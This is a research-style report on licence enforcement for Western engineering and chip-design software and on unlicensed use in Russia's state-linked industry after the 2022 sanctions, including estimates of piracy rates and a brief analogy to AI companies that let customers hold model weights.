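# Pirated engineering software in sanctioned countries and state-linked industry

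## What engineering software is and how vendors control its use

Engineering software lets engineers draw a product, calculate how it will behave and prepare it for manufacture. A few Western companies supply most of the leading programs. Autodesk, PTC and Ansys are American, Dassault Systèmes is French and Siemens is German. The main suppliers of chip-design software are Siemens and two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence.

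Engineers in Russia, China and Iran use some of these programs without the vendor's permission. Some of these engineers work for state-linked users, meaning state bodies, state-owned companies and contractors that work mainly for them. Licence enforcement is everything a vendor does to stop such use, from a technical check inside the program to a lawsuit. Whether enforcement works against a user with state backing depends on how the program reaches the user and what the user still needs from the vendor afterwards.

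### From drawing to finished part

To make the housing of a water pump, an engineer first draws it in a CAD (computer-aided design) program as a solid model with walls, bolt holes and a water channel. ENCY's *Understanding the Difference Between CAD, CAM, and CAE*, a guide from a maker of machining software, lists AutoCAD, SolidWorks and CATIA as typical choices. Autodesk makes AutoCAD, and Dassault makes SolidWorks and CATIA. Siemens sells NX and PTC sells Creo for the same job.

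The model then goes into simulation software, which computes how the housing will behave under load, heat or flow. The engineer applies the water pressure, and the program colours the model to show where the wall bends most. If it bends too far, the engineer thickens the wall and runs the simulation again. Ansys describes this loop as an important part of the work, and engineers can also automate it. Common programs for this include Ansys's own, Siemens' Simcenter and Dassault's Abaqus. Engineers simulate a missile fin in the same way, but apply the air loads in a turn, heat from friction, and vibration.

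CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) software, such as Mastercam, then works out the path of the cutting tool, and software on the machine tool turns those instructions into movement. A PLM (product lifecycle management) system, such as Siemens' Teamcenter, holds the firm's designs, parts lists and changes. Vendors sell these programs as connected ranges. Digital Engineering 24/7, a trade publication, names Autodesk, Dassault, Siemens and PTC as companies with both CAD and simulation products, and Siemens advertises that a design change in NX carries through to machining automatically. A firm that replaces one program may therefore have to rebuild its links to the others.

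Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. They describe a circuit in a specialised language, and the software converts the description into logic gates, places the gates, routes the wires between them and checks the result against the chip factory's rules. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the whole process at 12 to 24 months for an advanced chip and the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at over 85%. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so a team that changes one program must repeat every later stage. Factories also specify which checking programs their customers must use, and they supply the process design kit, the files that fit the software to their manufacturing process. The markets for EDA and other engineering software have begun to merge. Synopsys completed its $35 billion purchase of Ansys in July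 2025.

### Perpetual and subscription licences

The customer buys a right to use the program. A perpetual licence lets them use one version indefinitely, usually without later updates. A subscription licence lets them use the software only while they keep paying and the vendor keeps the account open.

The chip design vendors moved from perpetual to time-limited licences between roughly 2005 and 2015. Before that, as Kundojjala and colleagues describe, customers paid an extra 15 to 20% a year for updates, and in bad years many stopped paying and kept using the old version. Now the fee includes updates, and a customer who stops paying loses access to the software. The vendors wanted steadier revenue, but the change also gave them a way to cut a customer off.

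Under Autodesk's *Terms Of Use* (2026), customers likewise receive the software for a limited period only and must uninstall every copy when the subscription ends. Dassault still offers a perpetual licence for SolidWorks, with updates and support as a separate paid subscription. However, Dassault Systèmes' *Offering Specific Terms (OST) for SOLIDWORKS Desktop Release 2026 3DS Offerings* (2025) require the customer to reactivate each perpetual licence every year. Without reactivation, the program stops working, although the perpetual right continues. If Dassault refused to reactivate a licence, the customer would therefore lose the use of the software. It is unclear how far this applies in Russia, because Dassault suspended new business there in March 2022 and these terms cover a much later release.

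### How a licence check works

A licence check is code that runs when a program starts and looks for proof of a valid licence. In the simplest arrangement, called a node-locked licence, the proof is a small file that the vendor issues for one computer. The program checks this file to determine whether it may run on that machine. Siemens' *Types of Solid Edge Licenses* (2024) prints a sample for the CAD program Solid Edge, containing the product name, start and end dates, a hardware identifier and a digital signature that makes later changes to the file detectable. Revenera's *Hostids for Supported Platforms* (2026) describes the same principle in FlexNet, a licensing toolkit that many vendors use. According to Hexagon's *Overview of Node-Locked Licenses*, the first activation requires an internet connection, but after that only added options or software maintenance do, so a machine may need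 to connect only once.

A firm with many engineers usually wants to share licences. It buys a set of seats, and a licence server, a program on one of the firm's own computers, lends a seat to whoever starts the software. The software checks back with that server throughout the session, so it must stay connected to a network, but the connection need not leave the customer's building. Autodesk confirms in a 2021 guide for US government customers that its shared licences need no contact with Autodesk.

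The proof can also come from a dongle, a small hardware key that plugs into a USB port. Siemens' *NX License Error* recommends one for computers that have no suitable network adapter to supply an identifier.

An online account differs because the vendor keeps checking the subscription. Autodesk's *Get help with Account management* describes the process for a single named user, who must sign in and be connected to the internet the first time the program starts. After that, the program checks the subscription whenever it restarts or is online, and every 24 hours if it stays open. The user can work offline for up to 30 days before the program stops working.

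When a vendor uses a licence file, a licence server or a dongle, the customer has everything the licence check needs once it has been delivered. The check is code on a machine that the customer controls, so a sufficiently skilled person can tamper with it. Vendors accept some loss of control even over legitimate customers, because some work on air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection. Autodesk sells the US government a licence that runs on a computer with no connectivity, as well as accounts that can stay offline for one or three years.

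### Six levers

A vendor can try to stop someone from using its software through the technical check, the online account, updates, technical support, the courts and export rules. Each of these six methods depends on a condition that the vendor does not fully control.

The technical check works only if the program has not been altered. It can stop a former customer only if the license key expires, because a perpetual key gives the vendor no renewal to refuse. Some vendors also use software to detect unauthorized copies. A Dassault contract clause that appears in Law Insider's *Common use of Unauthorized Use Detection Clause in Contracts* allows the software to look for illicit copies and send data about them to the company. This kind of detection requires a network connection and only identifies the user, so the vendor must use other means to stop them.

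The online account works only if the user connects and the vendor can identify them. The vendor has the most control when the customer's files are stored on its servers. www1.ru's *Болт с резьбой на хитрую гайку* (2024), a Russian news report, described Autodesk blocking the accounts of Russian property developers who used VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Firms that kept their project documents only in Autodesk's cloud risked losing them and missing contract deadlines, a much smaller risk for an engineer who keeps drawings on a local disk.

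Withholding updates hurts only users who need new versions or new files. The pump designer can manage for years on an old CAD program, at least until a partner sends a file in a newer format. The chip designer often cannot. Factories impose more than 25,000 design rules at the 3-nanometre generation, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and software from before that generation does not cover them. Machine tool users are in a position closer to the pump designer's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR99 Software Controls* (2024), guidance from the US export control agency, describes a manufacturer that wants to send free monitoring software to past clients in Russia. The agency forbids this without a licence, but the clients' machines, delivered years earlier, are still running without the software.

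Technical support matters to users who have nobody else to ask. The vendor must also control the people who provide it, which is difficult. SOLIDWORKS provides live support through nearly 400 local resellers in more than 100 countries. A vendor may also hesitate to cut off support completely. When Dassault suspended new business in Russia, it still allowed for minimal support to existing customers not covered by the sanctions, Digital Engineering 24/7 reported.

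A lawsuit works only if the defendant has money, trade or staff in a country that will enforce the judgment. Vendors write their contracts to name courts that suit them. Autodesk sends disputes with customers in Europe and the Middle East to the courts of Ireland, and disputes with customers in mainland China to arbitration in Singapore. Dassault Systèmes chooses Massachusetts for SolidWorks customers everywhere outside mainland China. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a firm in Milan or Munich comply, but a Russian missile factory with no assets abroad has little reason to answer a summons from an Irish court.

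Export rules apply to suppliers, so they work only if suppliers comply and authorities can punish those that do not. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the EU has prohibited the supply of design and manufacturing software to the Russian government and Russian companies since 18 December 2023. The US rule followed in September 2024 and covers twelve kinds of software, including CAD, CAM and PLM. The Bureau of Industry and Security also counts updates as exports. A parallel US Treasury order bans cloud and IT support services for the same programs. These rules legally require vendors to withhold accounts, updates and support, which was previously their choice, but they do not disable copies that already run without any of the three.

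### Cracked copies and lapsed licences

Unlicensed use is any use the vendor does not permit, and the term covers people in quite different positions. Kristian Sneltvedt, who leads licence compliance at Autodesk, distinguishes cracked software from genuine software used without a proper licence.

A cracked copy is one whose licence check has been removed or bypassed. When an ordinary business uses one, the vendor usually demands money. In a thread on Autodesk's user forum, *Email from Autodesk about License Compliance, is this legit?*, a user quotes a message alleging a violation of copyright and industrial property, which could mean cracked copies or other unlicensed use. The message demanded €45,279 (€34,830 plus a 30% surcharge), to be spent on new subscriptions by 11 July 2024. The account is unverified, and the user was asking whether the message was genuine. It is consistent, though,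 with Sneltvedt's description of Autodesk's practice, in which the customer often has to buy genuine software to cover the unlicensed use, and in some cases past use as well.

Software has a lapsed licence when the user once paid for it but the vendor has since declared it unlicensed, as happened to Autodesk's Russian customers. Autodesk suspended its business in Russia in March 2022, but a timeline by the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, records that it kept supporting use of its software until a ban took effect on 20 March 2024. www1.ru's *AutoCAD всё* (2024) quotes Autodesk's letter to clients, which forbade any use by Russian legal entities. Alexey Ivanov, a design engineer, told the site that many construction firms had kept using AutoCAD after the 2022 withdrawal and that the letter would change nothing, because Autodesk had no leverage over them. The site's report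 on blocked accounts four months later suggests that he was too confident, at least about firms that relied on the cloud.

A working cracked copy means that the technical check failed, but software that still runs after its licence has lapsed may mean only that the vendor issued a key it could not revoke. An estimate of how much software in a country is unlicensed is therefore little evidence of how strong the technical checks are unless it counts the two cases separately.

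### The connection to AI model weights

AI companies face a related problem. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights file and suitable chips can run the model, so a thief who copies the file needs no account with the company that trained it. In on-premises deployment, a customer runs a vendor's software or model on its own machines. An AI company that allows this agrees to let the customer hold the file, much as a CAD vendor does when it licenses software for an air-gapped computer. Engineering software vendors have tried for decades to control programs on other people's machines, sometimes against state-backed users. Their experience is some evidence of what an AI company could still do once someone else has a copy of its model.

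## What stopped and what kept running in Russia after 2022

Western vendors began cutting off Russia in March 2022, when engineers across the country already had their programs installed. Autodesk held about 90% of the market for construction design software and about half in mechanical engineering, according to two Russian industry figures whom www1.ru cited. The cut-off took two and a half years. Vendors started it voluntarily, and the EU and the US later made it compulsory.

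### The vendors' suspensions in 2022

Autodesk suspended its Russian business on 2 March 2022. Schnitger Corporation's *The PLMish world steps up to support Ukraine* (2022), an analyst's round-up from two days later, quotes Autodesk as saying it was ready to consider further limits if sanctions expanded. WN Hub's *Autodesk has suspended its activities in Russia* described the move as a temporary shutdown. Dassault Systèmes (2022) announced a suspension on 9 March.

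Some vendors allowed for continued support of existing customers. Altair (2022), an American maker of simulation software, stopped new business on 11 March and paused all dealings with customers under sanctions, but promised to keep supporting its other customers. Dassault made a similar exception for minimal support. But Maplesoft (2022), a Canadian maker of mathematical software, suspended all its business in Russia in May.

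Autodesk, which had already suspended its business in Russia, announced in a 22 August update to *Responding to the crisis in Ukraine* (2022) that it would leave the market and part with its Russian staff. The KSE Institute reports that Autodesk had 31 employees in Russia in 2021 and that its Russian company was liquidated on 6 October 2023. Autodesk nevertheless supported the use of its software in Russia until March 2024.

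Vendors largely decided for themselves what to stop providing to customers who were not under sanctions. US sanctions on Russian industry did not yet cover ordinary CAD software, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) explains, and the EU had not banned it either.

### Bans on supply and a notice about use

On 18 December 2023, the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878* (2023) forbade anyone under EU jurisdiction to "sell, supply, transfer, export, or provide" design and manufacturing software, directly or indirectly, to the Russian government or to organisations established in Russia. It also banned related technical assistance. Vendors had until 20 March 2024 to wind up existing contracts. The European Commission's *Software* (2024), a set of answers for companies, confirms that downloads and updates count as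 supply and states that the ban is meant to deprive Russian users of the latest software.

The EU ban covers only what suppliers do. It does not forbid a Russian engineer from opening a program already on the computer, and EU law would also not bind a purely Russian firm.

Autodesk itself banned the use of its software in its March 2024 letter, which www1.ru linked to the EU package. Andrei Seravkin, who runs the Russian CAD company Nanosoft, described the notice in Interfax's *Thousands of engineers cannot be transferred to another product* (2025). He said Autodesk wrote to all its Russian customers that everything they used was now unlicensed, which made people who had paid for their software de facto "pirates".

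Seravkin had a commercial reason to present foreign vendors as unreliable, because Nanosoft sells a replacement for AutoCAD and was preparing a share offering when he gave the interview. But his account of the notice fits the quoted letter and the date in the KSE Institute's timeline.

The US announced two restrictions in June 2024. The order from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024), covered support and cloud services and took effect on 12 September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's licence requirement for design programs and their updates took effect on 16 September. In its guidance, OFAC connects its order with a G7 effort to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT.

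The bans have gaps. The European Commission advises that an EU vendor may keep serving a multinational client with Russian affiliates unless the client seems to be buying mainly for them. National authorities in the EU can approve supplies to Russian subsidiaries of Western companies. The US licence requirement does not apply to firms that work only in medicine or farming. Neither the EU list of 2023 nor the US list of 2024 names simulation software, although the EU list includes "typical components" of the design suites it covers.

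### Cloud storage

Autodesk could enforce its notice directly where a customer's work sat on Autodesk's own servers. The accounts it blocked in July 2024 were on BIM 360, a service in which construction firms keep shared digital models of their buildings. Some developers had connected through VPNs, and www1.ru reported that others had bought licences through Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and other countries. Both methods stopped working when Autodesk blocked the accounts, because it controlled the login and the files, and the customer had no program to tamper with.

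The evidence that firms lost access to their files is stronger than the evidence that the files were permanently destroyed. www1.ru took its account from the Russian business outlet RBC, which cited unnamed developers. They reported that some companies could no longer reach their models, which is quite believable because closing an account is enough to cause this. The article's headline describes Autodesk destroying all project documentation, but the body says only that Autodesk could erase the data and leave the account, or delete the company's profile altogether. It names no firm that permanently lost its files and gives no total. The missed deadlines and damages of millions are also a warning about what could happen to firms that kept no other copy.

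Other cloud vendors set the same March 2024 deadline. Microsoft wrote to Russian customers that it would close its cloud products to them on 20 March, according to Mind.ua's *Russian business cut off from Microsoft cloud services*. Komersant ukrainskyi's *Microsoft and Amazon to cut Russian business off from cloud services* (2024) added that Amazon would do the same and that customers would lose both the products and the data in them. The affected software was mostly for sales records and business analysis. Both articles describe the cut-off as still to come, so they are good evidence of what the vendors intended but don't show how much data anyone lost.

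### Programs that went on working

Programs on customers' own computers were affected differently. An ordinary Autodesk subscription should have stopped soon after Autodesk closed the account, because the program runs for at most 30 days without contacting the company. A program with a perpetual licence often needs no such contact and could go on working. Autodesk's letter changed the customer's legal position but did not alter the installed software.

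In May 2025, more than a year after the EU ban's deadline, Seravkin was still describing customers who used Autodesk and other foreign programs. www1.ru's *Russia Lacks Domestic Programs to Replace Sanctioned Software for Large-Scale Production*, published when the EU adopted the ban, had warned that even licences Russian firms had paid for in advance would stop working. This may have been right about some subscriptions, but it was wrong as a general forecast.

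The firms "still using" the software included some with old perpetual licences, some with subscriptions from a third country, and some with cracked copies. Seravkin gives no breakdown, so many subscriptions may have stopped working in March 2024 and their users may soon have switched to cracked copies of the same program. In that case, the vendor's check would have ended the paid subscriptions without stopping those customers from using the software.

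Nanosoft, which sells the closest substitute for AutoCAD, reported that its revenue rose by 16% in 2024, to 4.1 billion roubles. That is about the growth rate Seravkin gives for the whole market. This is only a rough test, but Nanosoft would probably have grown much faster if AutoCAD had stopped working across Russia that year.

There is one piece of contrary evidence, an April 2024 item in the KSE Institute's timeline, which reports that Autodesk had stopped access in Russia even to pirated versions of its software. The timeline does not explain how. Autodesk could plausibly have disabled altered copies that still contacted its servers, or the online functions inside them, but it is hard to see how it could have disabled copies that never connected. The continued use that Seravkin describes also counts against a general shutdown.

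Many of the larger users had kept their software offline. Seravkin says that many medium-sized and large customers restrict their designers' internet access and put them on a separate part of the company network. He says they do this partly because of how Western vendors behave, since a vendor with a cloud product can take away both the tool and the data. Autodesk's blocking of accounts gave firms more reason to work offline. Isolating designers also prevents the program from reporting unlicensed use to the vendor.

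OFAC wanted the bans to disrupt the defence industry, but the users whose losses the press reported in July 2024 were companies that build housing. Seravkin estimates that state-owned companies and their closest contractors make up more than half of the Russian market, and security considerations keep them from making full use of cloud services.

### Frozen versions and missing support

After a vendor leaves, its installed programs stay at the version they had. Much engineering software can still work properly without regular updates, although the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the update ban in its June 2024 rule by saying that software needs them. The bureau came close to conceding this point two months later, in a second rule on Russia and Belarus. That rule extended the restrictions to the software built into computer-controlled machine tools, which turns instructions from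 a CAM program into movement. The bureau accepted that machines already in Russia probably had some version of this software installed. It aimed to block updates that modernise older machines or repair defects found after delivery, and expected that the machines would be less useful without them.

So a Russian factory can keep cutting metal with the software that came with its machine, but it can't lawfully get fixes for that version's faults. How much harm this does is unknown. The two rules show that lawful updates ended, and they include the claim that the loss will hurt, but they give no estimate of how much.

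Vendors' own statements show that they withdrew or reduced support, but the effects are harder to document. The most concrete testimony comes from Bloomberg's *Russian Industry Faces Code Crisis as Critical Software Pulled*, published in mid-2022. In it, Sergey Dunaev, chief information officer of the steelmaker Severstal, said that equipment makers often refuse to show clients the code that runs their plants, so a plant's own staff may be unable to repair the software when it fails. Some steel products need accuracy within a few hundredths of a millimetre, and a small deviation can make them worthless. Dunaev also feared that a software crash would break equipment whose spare parts had become hard to find, and proposed that companies share a database of spares. He did not report that any of these problems had happened.

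Old versions also cause trouble when engineers exchange files. The trouble may be modest for flat drawings, since an industry source told www1.ru that most Russian alternatives to AutoCAD have a compatible file format. Three-dimensional models for manufacturing are harder to exchange. According to Seravkin, firms with mixed software have to transfer models through neutral formats, which programs from different makers can all read, and the transfer usually introduces errors. Someone must then check and correct the model before the factory can use it. In high-precision work, a small error in a dimension can spoil the part. Seravkin was describing mixed software in general and gave no count of failed transfers, but any firm that replaces one program at a time will face this problem.

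### Moving thousands of engineers

Companies can replace an ageing foreign program with a Russian one. For a large customer, Seravkin says, this can mean moving 2,000 to 3,000 engineers to the new software, retraining them and changing the way the business works. He has a reason to stress the difficulty, because it excuses slow sales. But SecurityLab, a Russian technology news site with no product to sell, describes similar work for carmakers that give up a foreign PLM system: transferring engineering data, making digital models compatible, introducing new working procedures and training staff.

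How fully Russian software can replace foreign products depends on the type of program. According to a December 2023 article on www1.ru, it could fully replace them for basic 3D modelling and drawings. The article put the extent of replacement at 40 to 70% for simulation and machine-tool programming, and below 40% for product lifecycle management. It does not explain how these percentages were calculated, so they are best read as a ranking. *У российского ПО для станкостроения нашлось 16 «белых пятен»* (2026), from the Russian IT news outlet CNews, is consistent with that ranking. It reports 16 areas of machine-tool software in which Russian products do not exist or lag far behind foreign ones.

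PLM systems have been especially hard to give up. SecurityLab reported that in October 2026 Russia's digital ministry was still proposing incentives, starting in 2028, to speed up carmakers' move away from foreign PLM. This proposal is better evidence of continued dependence than the statements of vendors on either side, because a ministry has little reason to offer incentives for a change that has already happened.

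A firm may buy Russian software without switching to it. Seravkin expected customers to adopt Russian software on paper within a few years but called it an open question whether they would do so in practice. CNews' *ИТ-импортозамещение разгонит рынок инженерного ПО с 65 до 119 миллиардов* (November 2026) reported that many companies buy Russian programs as a formality and hardly use them. Engineers at these companies may still work in foreign programs.

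### Malware in cracked copies

A user whose lawful copy stopped working could turn to a cracked one, at the risk of malware. Whoever removed the licence check altered the program, and the user cannot easily tell what else they changed. A genuine copy with a lapsed licence carries a different risk, because the vendor no longer sends it security fixes.

The available figures for the malware risk come from Autodesk's marketing. *Your AutoCAD software license is nonvalid* says that 30 to 70% of pirated copies of Autodesk's leading programs are infected. *Work Safer with Genuine AutoCAD* says that companies installing pirated software have a one in three chance of getting malware. The 30 to 70% range is very wide, the two pages measure different things, both urge the reader to buy a subscription, and neither is about Russia. The figures support the view that the risk is real, but they are little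 help in estimating how many Russian design offices it has affected.

In July 2026 CNews published an account by the IT company Softline of targeted attacks on construction firms through engineering software, though the firms were in Southeast Asia. Isolating a Russian design office's network would also make it much harder for spyware to send drawings out, but it would not stop malicious code from damaging the files.

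### The crisis that analysts expected

Bloomberg's 2022 article collected the main predictions of an industrial software crisis. Elena Semenovskaya, an analyst at the research firm IDC, thought that a shortage of design and manufacturing software would hold back development, and that relying on piracy and outdated copies was unsustainable. Pavel Sorokin, then first deputy energy minister, said that domestic products made up 5 to 10% of the oil and gas industry's specialised software and were often "suboptimal". Maxim Basov, chairman of the farming company Ros Agro, admitted that its meat plants depended critically on European production software, and that the company did not yet know what it would do if something happened to it.

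Piracy and outdated copies have lasted longer than the phrase "dead end" suggests. More than four years later, CNews still puts unlicensed use at up to 70%, and the government is still trying to persuade carmakers to give up foreign systems. Factory shutdowns caused by the withdrawal of engineering software would have been the strongest sales argument for Nanosoft and its competitors, but Seravkin mentioned none. He spoke of legal exposure, lost cloud data and the labour of switching. Severstal's owner said steel output fell by 25 to 30% in the months after the invasion, but Bloomberg did not attribute the fall to software, and sanctions and the war had disrupted the industry in many other ways.

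Semenovskaya's milder claim, that the shortage would slow development, may well be correct. Engineers with old simulation software can still design a pump, but they may take longer or settle for a heavier one. Measuring this effect would require knowing how long Russian firms took to develop comparable products before and after 2022. Neither the US rules nor the Russian executives' accounts of the loss include such figures.

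## How much engineering software in Russia is unlicensed

The Russian press usually puts the unlicensed share of the country's engineering software at 70%. The number comes from Nanosoft, which makes the CAD program nanoCAD. Its head, Andrei Seravkin, told Interfax in May 2025 that the company estimated the piracy rate had risen from 65% in 2023 to 70% in 2024.

### Where the 70% comes from

Seravkin's figure includes software with lapsed licences as well as cracked copies. He attributed the rise to Western vendors invalidating licences that Russian customers had paid for, some in 2023 and others, including Autodesk's, in 2024. SecurityLab therefore describes the 70% as unlicensed and "formally unlicensed" software.

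Seravkin gave no method and did not say whether the 70% is a share of installed copies, workplaces or money. The figure could differ depending on the measure, because many engineers may have a paid-for copy of nanoCAD and a cracked copy of AutoCAD on the same computer. A count of copies would include one licensed and one unlicensed copy, but a count of workplaces would have to classify the whole workplace as one or the other.

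Nanosoft deals with design offices every day, so its guess is probably informed. But it competes with the foreign programs and was preparing its share offering at the time, and investors can see a high rate of unlicensed use as a large supply of future customers.

No newer estimate seems to have replaced this one. Kommersant's *Проектировать — не строить* (November 2026) gives "up to 70%" and credits Nanosoft, but doesn't say which year the figure covers. CNews took the same figure from a summary of that article. SecurityLab, writing a month earlier, still quoted the estimate for 2024. The three outlets are most likely repeating one estimate, so their agreement is not evidence that the level held steady through 2025 and 2026.

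### Older surveys and an independent one

BSA, a trade group for software companies, published software piracy rates by country for many years, using calculations by the research firm IDC. IDC estimated how much software people had installed on their PCs, subtracted what it believed vendors had sold, and treated the rest as unlicensed. By this measure, Russia's rate fell from 87% in 2004 to 62% in 2017.

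The Economist argued in 2005 that the survey's samples might not be representative and that for some countries it relied on guesses. Critics also commonly objected that BSA's early loss figures priced unlicensed copies as if their users would otherwise have bought them, though many would not have. BSA's members also stood to gain from stricter enforcement, much as Nanosoft does now.

The BSA rates cover all PC software, including operating systems and office programs, so Nanosoft's 65% is not a continuation of the 62%. Unlike Nanosoft's method, IDC's subtraction would also miss most lapsed licences, because vendors had sold those copies. The old surveys do suggest that unlicensed use was very common in Russia long before Western vendors left, which is a reason not to attribute the whole 70% to their withdrawal. Seravkin attributes only the last five points to the licences that vendors outlawed.

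*Цифровая трансформация машиностроения* (2026), from Moscow's HSE University, reports on a 2025 survey of more than 1,700 Russian machine builders, conducted independently of software vendors. About 55% used digital design and modelling systems, including 30% that used them widely and the rest to a limited extent. The published results give neither the country of origin of those systems nor their licence status. But because about 45% of the firms did not use such software, even if 70% of engineering software is unlicensed, the share of firms using unlicensed copies would be well below 70%.

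### The claim that Russian vendors make most sales

A second figure seems to contradict the first. In May 2025 Sergei Sych, a product director at Nanosoft's development company, said that Russian products already made up more than 80% of the engineering software supplied in the country. He made the remark in *Как инженерный отечественный софт вышел на траекторию роста* (2025), an article on the website of the IT company Korus Consulting, and attributed the figure to unnamed experts. Both figures therefore reached the public through one firm.

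The 80% figure is more plausible than it first looks. Once the Western vendors left, Russian companies would have taken most of the remaining sales even if very few engineers had changed programs, because sales figures don't include firms that keep using foreign programs without paying.

The two claims are compatible because one is about sales and the other is about use. Seravkin estimates that 70 of every 100 seats in use are unlicensed, where a seat is one engineer's working copy of a program. If Russian vendors supply 80% of the 30 licensed seats, they account for 24 and foreign vendors for 6. Russian companies can then have 80% of sales while about a quarter of engineers use their products.

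This calculation assumes that seats and revenue divide in the same way, which may not be true because prices differ. Seravkin says that construction and mechanical engineering bring in about the same revenue although construction has twice as many licences, so a licence in mechanical engineering brings in about twice as much. The people quoted in Korus Consulting's article disagree about whether Russian programs are cheaper than foreign ones. If a foreign seat cost twice as much as a Russian one, 80% of revenue would correspond to about 27 seats, compared with 20 if it cost half as much, a difference too small to change the overall conclusion.

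The assumption that one year's sales resemble the software already installed is much weaker. Engineers keep programs for years, so the mix of software in use changes more slowly than the mix being sold. Kommersant, citing research by the consultancy J'son & Partners, reports that Russian CAD had reached 90% of official purchases by the end of 2023 but made up only 15 to 20% of the licences in use.

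These figures allow a rough test of the method. Seravkin's estimate for 2023 leaves 35 licensed seats in every 100. Applying the 90% share of purchases to them would give Russian vendors about 32 seats. The real number was 15 to 20 if "licences in use" means all seats, or 5 to 7 if it means only paid-for seats. Both ranges are far below 32, so the 24 in the example for 2024 is more likely to be too high than too low.

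The test also casts some doubt on the rise in the unlicensed share from 65 to 70%. On the first reading, 15 to 20 of the 35 licensed seats at the end of 2023 still belonged to foreign vendors. Seravkin says that Western vendors had invalidated all their licences by the end of 2024. That should have raised the unlicensed share by 15 to 20 points, but he reports a rise of only five. The numbers fit only if many firms switched to Russian programs within the year or many foreign licences stayed valid. They may also be too rough to compare from one year to the next.

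### Buying without using

Some of the 24 Russian seats may have been bought but never used. Nikolai Flyagin, a department head at the IT company Softline, told Kommersant that the construction regulator requires a digital model of the building when a project goes for expert review, but does not always check whether anyone uses the model on the building site. A firm can satisfy the rule by buying the program. Flyagin was talking about building models, but the same incentive exists wherever the state checks what software a firm has bought and not what its engineers use.

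Private firms under less pressure often did not buy Russian replacements. Anna Nikitchenko, managing partner of the consultancy O2Consulting, said in the Korus Consulting article that companies preferred to "freeze" their foreign systems because they had already invested heavily in them and the Russian ones had fewer features. She expected many of these companies to resume paying for maintenance if the foreign vendors came back.

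www1.ru's *Russian Industrial Software Market Grew by 17.6% in 2024* cites a study by the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and SK Capital, according to which 90% of CAD products are formally domestic but less than 15% of companies use them. These figures are so close to J'son's that the two may share a source, so they should not be counted as independent confirmations.

ComNews' *Около 90% рабочих мест в строительной отрасли оснащены зарубежным ПО* (2026) put the share of construction workplaces with foreign software at about 90% in July 2026. The main reason it gave was that it is difficult to move designers off a program they are used to. A workplace can also have a Russian program, so the figure does not limit Russian vendors to the other 10%, but it is hard to reconcile with a general move away from AutoCAD.

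Even supporters of Russian software see getting companies to use it as an unsolved problem. Artem Sheikin, a senator who works on digital policy, argued in Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Сенатор Шейкин назвал условия роста российского рынка инженерного ПО* (2026) that a company is unlikely to buy more if its engineers must correct files by hand or run one project in two systems. He wanted the state to judge its support partly by whether customers keep using the programs and take them to new projects, which suggests that purchases alone don't show this.

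Job advertisements could provide a check that does not depend on vendors, because employers have little reason to ask for a program they don't use. Regularly counting the Russian advertisements that mention AutoCAD, SolidWorks or nanoCAD would show whether the programs in use are changing, but not who has a valid licence.

### What the market forecasts measure

Russia's engineering software market is forecast to grow quickly, which might suggest that unlicensed use is shrinking. In an October 2024 study cited by Seravkin, the consultancy Strategy Partners valued the market at 27 billion roubles in 2023 and forecast 74 billion by 2030. In May 2025, Sych put it at 32 billion, which matches the growth of 16 to 18% a year that Seravkin describes.

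In November 2026 J'son & Partners published a much larger forecast, of 65.2 billion roubles in 2025 (about $800 million) rising to 118.7 billion in 2030. The difference comes from what J'son counted, not from a doubling of the market. Its total includes IT services and covers software for construction and surveying, but leaves out the programs that mechanical engineers use, so the two forecasts can't be joined into one trend. CNews' *Траты промышленных предприятий на программное обеспечение выросли на 19%* (2026) gives a still larger figure, 145 billion roubles in 2025, for industrial companies' spending on software of every kind.

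All these totals measure spending, so they exclude cracked and lapsed copies. The paid market can grow because firms replace unlicensed programs, prices rise, or firms buy Russian licences to comply with rules on domestic software. J'son names these rules among the main drivers. Growth in building work is an unlikely cause at present, since Kommersant cites official statistics showing that construction fell by 2.1% in the first nine months of 2026.

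If 30 paid seats in every 100 bring in 32 billion roubles, 100 paid seats at the same average price would bring in about 107 billion. This estimate is too high for the same reason BSA's old loss figures were, because many users would drop the software rather than pay for it. But even a small part of the 75 billion difference would be a lot of money for Nanosoft, which has revenue of 4.1 billion.

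### How large the unlicensed share probably is

More than half of the engineering software in use in Russia at the end of 2024 was probably unlicensed, in the broad sense that includes lapsed licences. This conclusion does not depend on Nanosoft's 70% figure. If Russian programs held 15 to 20 of every 100 seats at the end of 2023, foreign programs held most of the other 80 to 85. For unlicensed use to be below half at the end of 2024, at least 30 of those seats would have needed valid licences, mostly from vendors that had left the country. A rapid switch to Russian programs could also have lowered the share, but the signs of actual use suggest this did not happen.

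The exact level is much less certain, and 60, 70 and 80 per cent are all plausible. The margin of error is almost certainly larger than the five-point rise, and the 2024 figure is not a reliable estimate for 2026.

There is also no usable estimate of how much of the total is cracked copies and how much is lapsed licences, so the 70% is weak evidence of how often technical checks fail. The figure is an average across all users, including housing developers and machine builders, and Seravkin gave no separate rate for state-owned companies and their contractors.

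## How Russian arms makers and state companies keep Western software

The best evidence of unlicensed software in Russian weapons plants comes from the plants' suppliers, because nobody has published a count of the programs. In June 2024 IStories, an independent Russian investigative outlet, published an investigation in which a reporter posed as a customer and contacted Russian suppliers of machine tools and product lifecycle management (PLM) systems. Siemens, PTC and Dassault dominate the Russian PLM market, and all three formally comply with the sanctions.

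The investigation describes offers to the reporter, who bought nothing, and salespeople have reason to play down problems to a possible client. But some of what they said would embarrass their employers, and IStories obtained financial documents linking several of the suppliers to arms makers.

### Old perpetual licences

An employee of PLM Ural, a long-standing Siemens supplier in Yekaterinburg, said the company still had a pool of perpetual licences to sell. The software probably dated from 2021 or 2022 and could not receive updates. The employee expected it to run for another 10 to 15 years, with PLM Ural's specialists fixing any faults. Siemens could not switch it off because the licence file worked without contacting Siemens. The employee said many defence enterprises had closed installations of this kind, and a Russian PLM specialist told IStories this was accurate.

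This route passes the technical check without tampering because the key is genuine, and it does not involve the online account. Export rules can do little to stop it, since the licence, the seller and the buyer are all already in Russia. Siemens can withhold only updates and support.

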